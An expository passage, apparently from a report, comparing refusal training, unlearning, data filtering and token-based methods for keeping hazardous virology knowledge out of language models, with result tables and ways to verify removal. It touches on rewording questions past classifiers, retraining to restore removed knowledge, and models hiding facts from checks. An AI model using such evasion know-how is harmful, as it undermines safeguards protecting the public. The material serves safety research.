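The table gives results for a model with 14 billion weights that had to write its own answers. The virology questions are legitimate but close to the hazardous ones. An answer counted as containing usable hazardous detail if any of three model judges found some.

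| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

Token Inoculation was more useful on virology than refusal training alone, but it revealed hazardous detail twice as often. The unlearned model almost never refused and usually answered wrongly, but some of its wrong answers still contained usable detail, so a low test score does not guarantee harmless answers. Each row is based on a single run.

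To find out whether the knowledge itself made refusals more precise, Lee, Han and Yun ran a randomised experiment. They started from one partly trained model and varied the share of hazardous questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100% in five steps. The refusals and everything else in the training stayed the same. They planned five runs at each step and analysed 24 in total. For each run they measured

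selectivity = 1 − (share of benign questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused)

Refusal precision is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions equally often. Its rank correlation with the number of hazardous questions the model could still answer when given the special token was 0.54 (0.68 in a version with longer answers), so models that had kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more precisely.

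Randomising the correct answers makes this evidence stronger than a comparison between unrelated models. But the reported correlation uses the knowledge each model ended up with, which also varied by chance between runs. Wrong answers might also have blurred the difference between hazardous and benign questions in some other way. Every run started from a model already trained on the hazardous papers, so the experiment did not test what happens when a developer filters them out of the training data.

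Rathi and Radford did test that, and their result seems to point the other way. They trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on data with medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

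The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can refuse all medical questions by recognizing that they are unfamiliar, but to refuse only dangerous virology questions, it has to tell them apart from others in the same field. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were worse at this kind of distinction, such as telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer who can do without a whole field can therefore combine filtering with refusals, but one who needs a precise boundary inside the field may have to leave the knowledge in the model and guard it.

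### How anyone could verify that the knowledge is gone

Anderson's requirements describe a check on access, and once the knowledge is removed from the weights, there is no access to it there to check. Complete mediation is then automatic for that copy, whatever task Ben gives the model. But a search tool can put restricted documents in the context, so the company still needs the access check on its files.

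Ben has no mechanism to tamper with. Carl can retrain the model, but he needs the recipe to put Process K back, and if he already has the recipe, he gains nothing from the model. This argument is weaker for hazardous expertise, because someone might have papers they can't use on their own and train a model on them to get help.

With filtering, an engineer can verify removal by examining the training data instead of the weights. If the recipe and everything derived from it stayed out of training, no weight can depend on it. The engineer only has to check the software that selected the files and the records of where each file came from. A forgotten copy in somebody's email would break the guarantee, but people can search for one.

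For hazardous expertise, a classifier has to identify what to leave out of the training data, and nobody can prove that it does so correctly. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold helps, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Unlike classifiers that guard a running model, a training-data classifier finishes before Ben sends his first message, so he can't reword a question until it gets through. But if it misses something, the developer has to train the model again or try unlearning.

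After unlearning, evidence about whether the model still contains the recipe for Process K has to come from the model itself. Suppose the company lists 1,000 possible values for each of the recipe's five settings and ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A model with no information about the recipe would have about a one in 10 billion chance of placing the true value in the top ten for all five settings, so that result would show that the recipe was still there. Poor rankings would not show that it was gone, because another way of asking might bring it out.

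Deeb and Roger's retraining test is harder to pass, but they point out that it can also miss knowledge that remains. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on 40 recipes might not uncover the other ten. The experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest also comparing how fast the unlearned model relearns the knowledge with how fast a model that never had it learns it. If the unlearned model were much faster, that would again show that something remained. But the company would have to train the second model on filtered data, and could then simply use that model instead.
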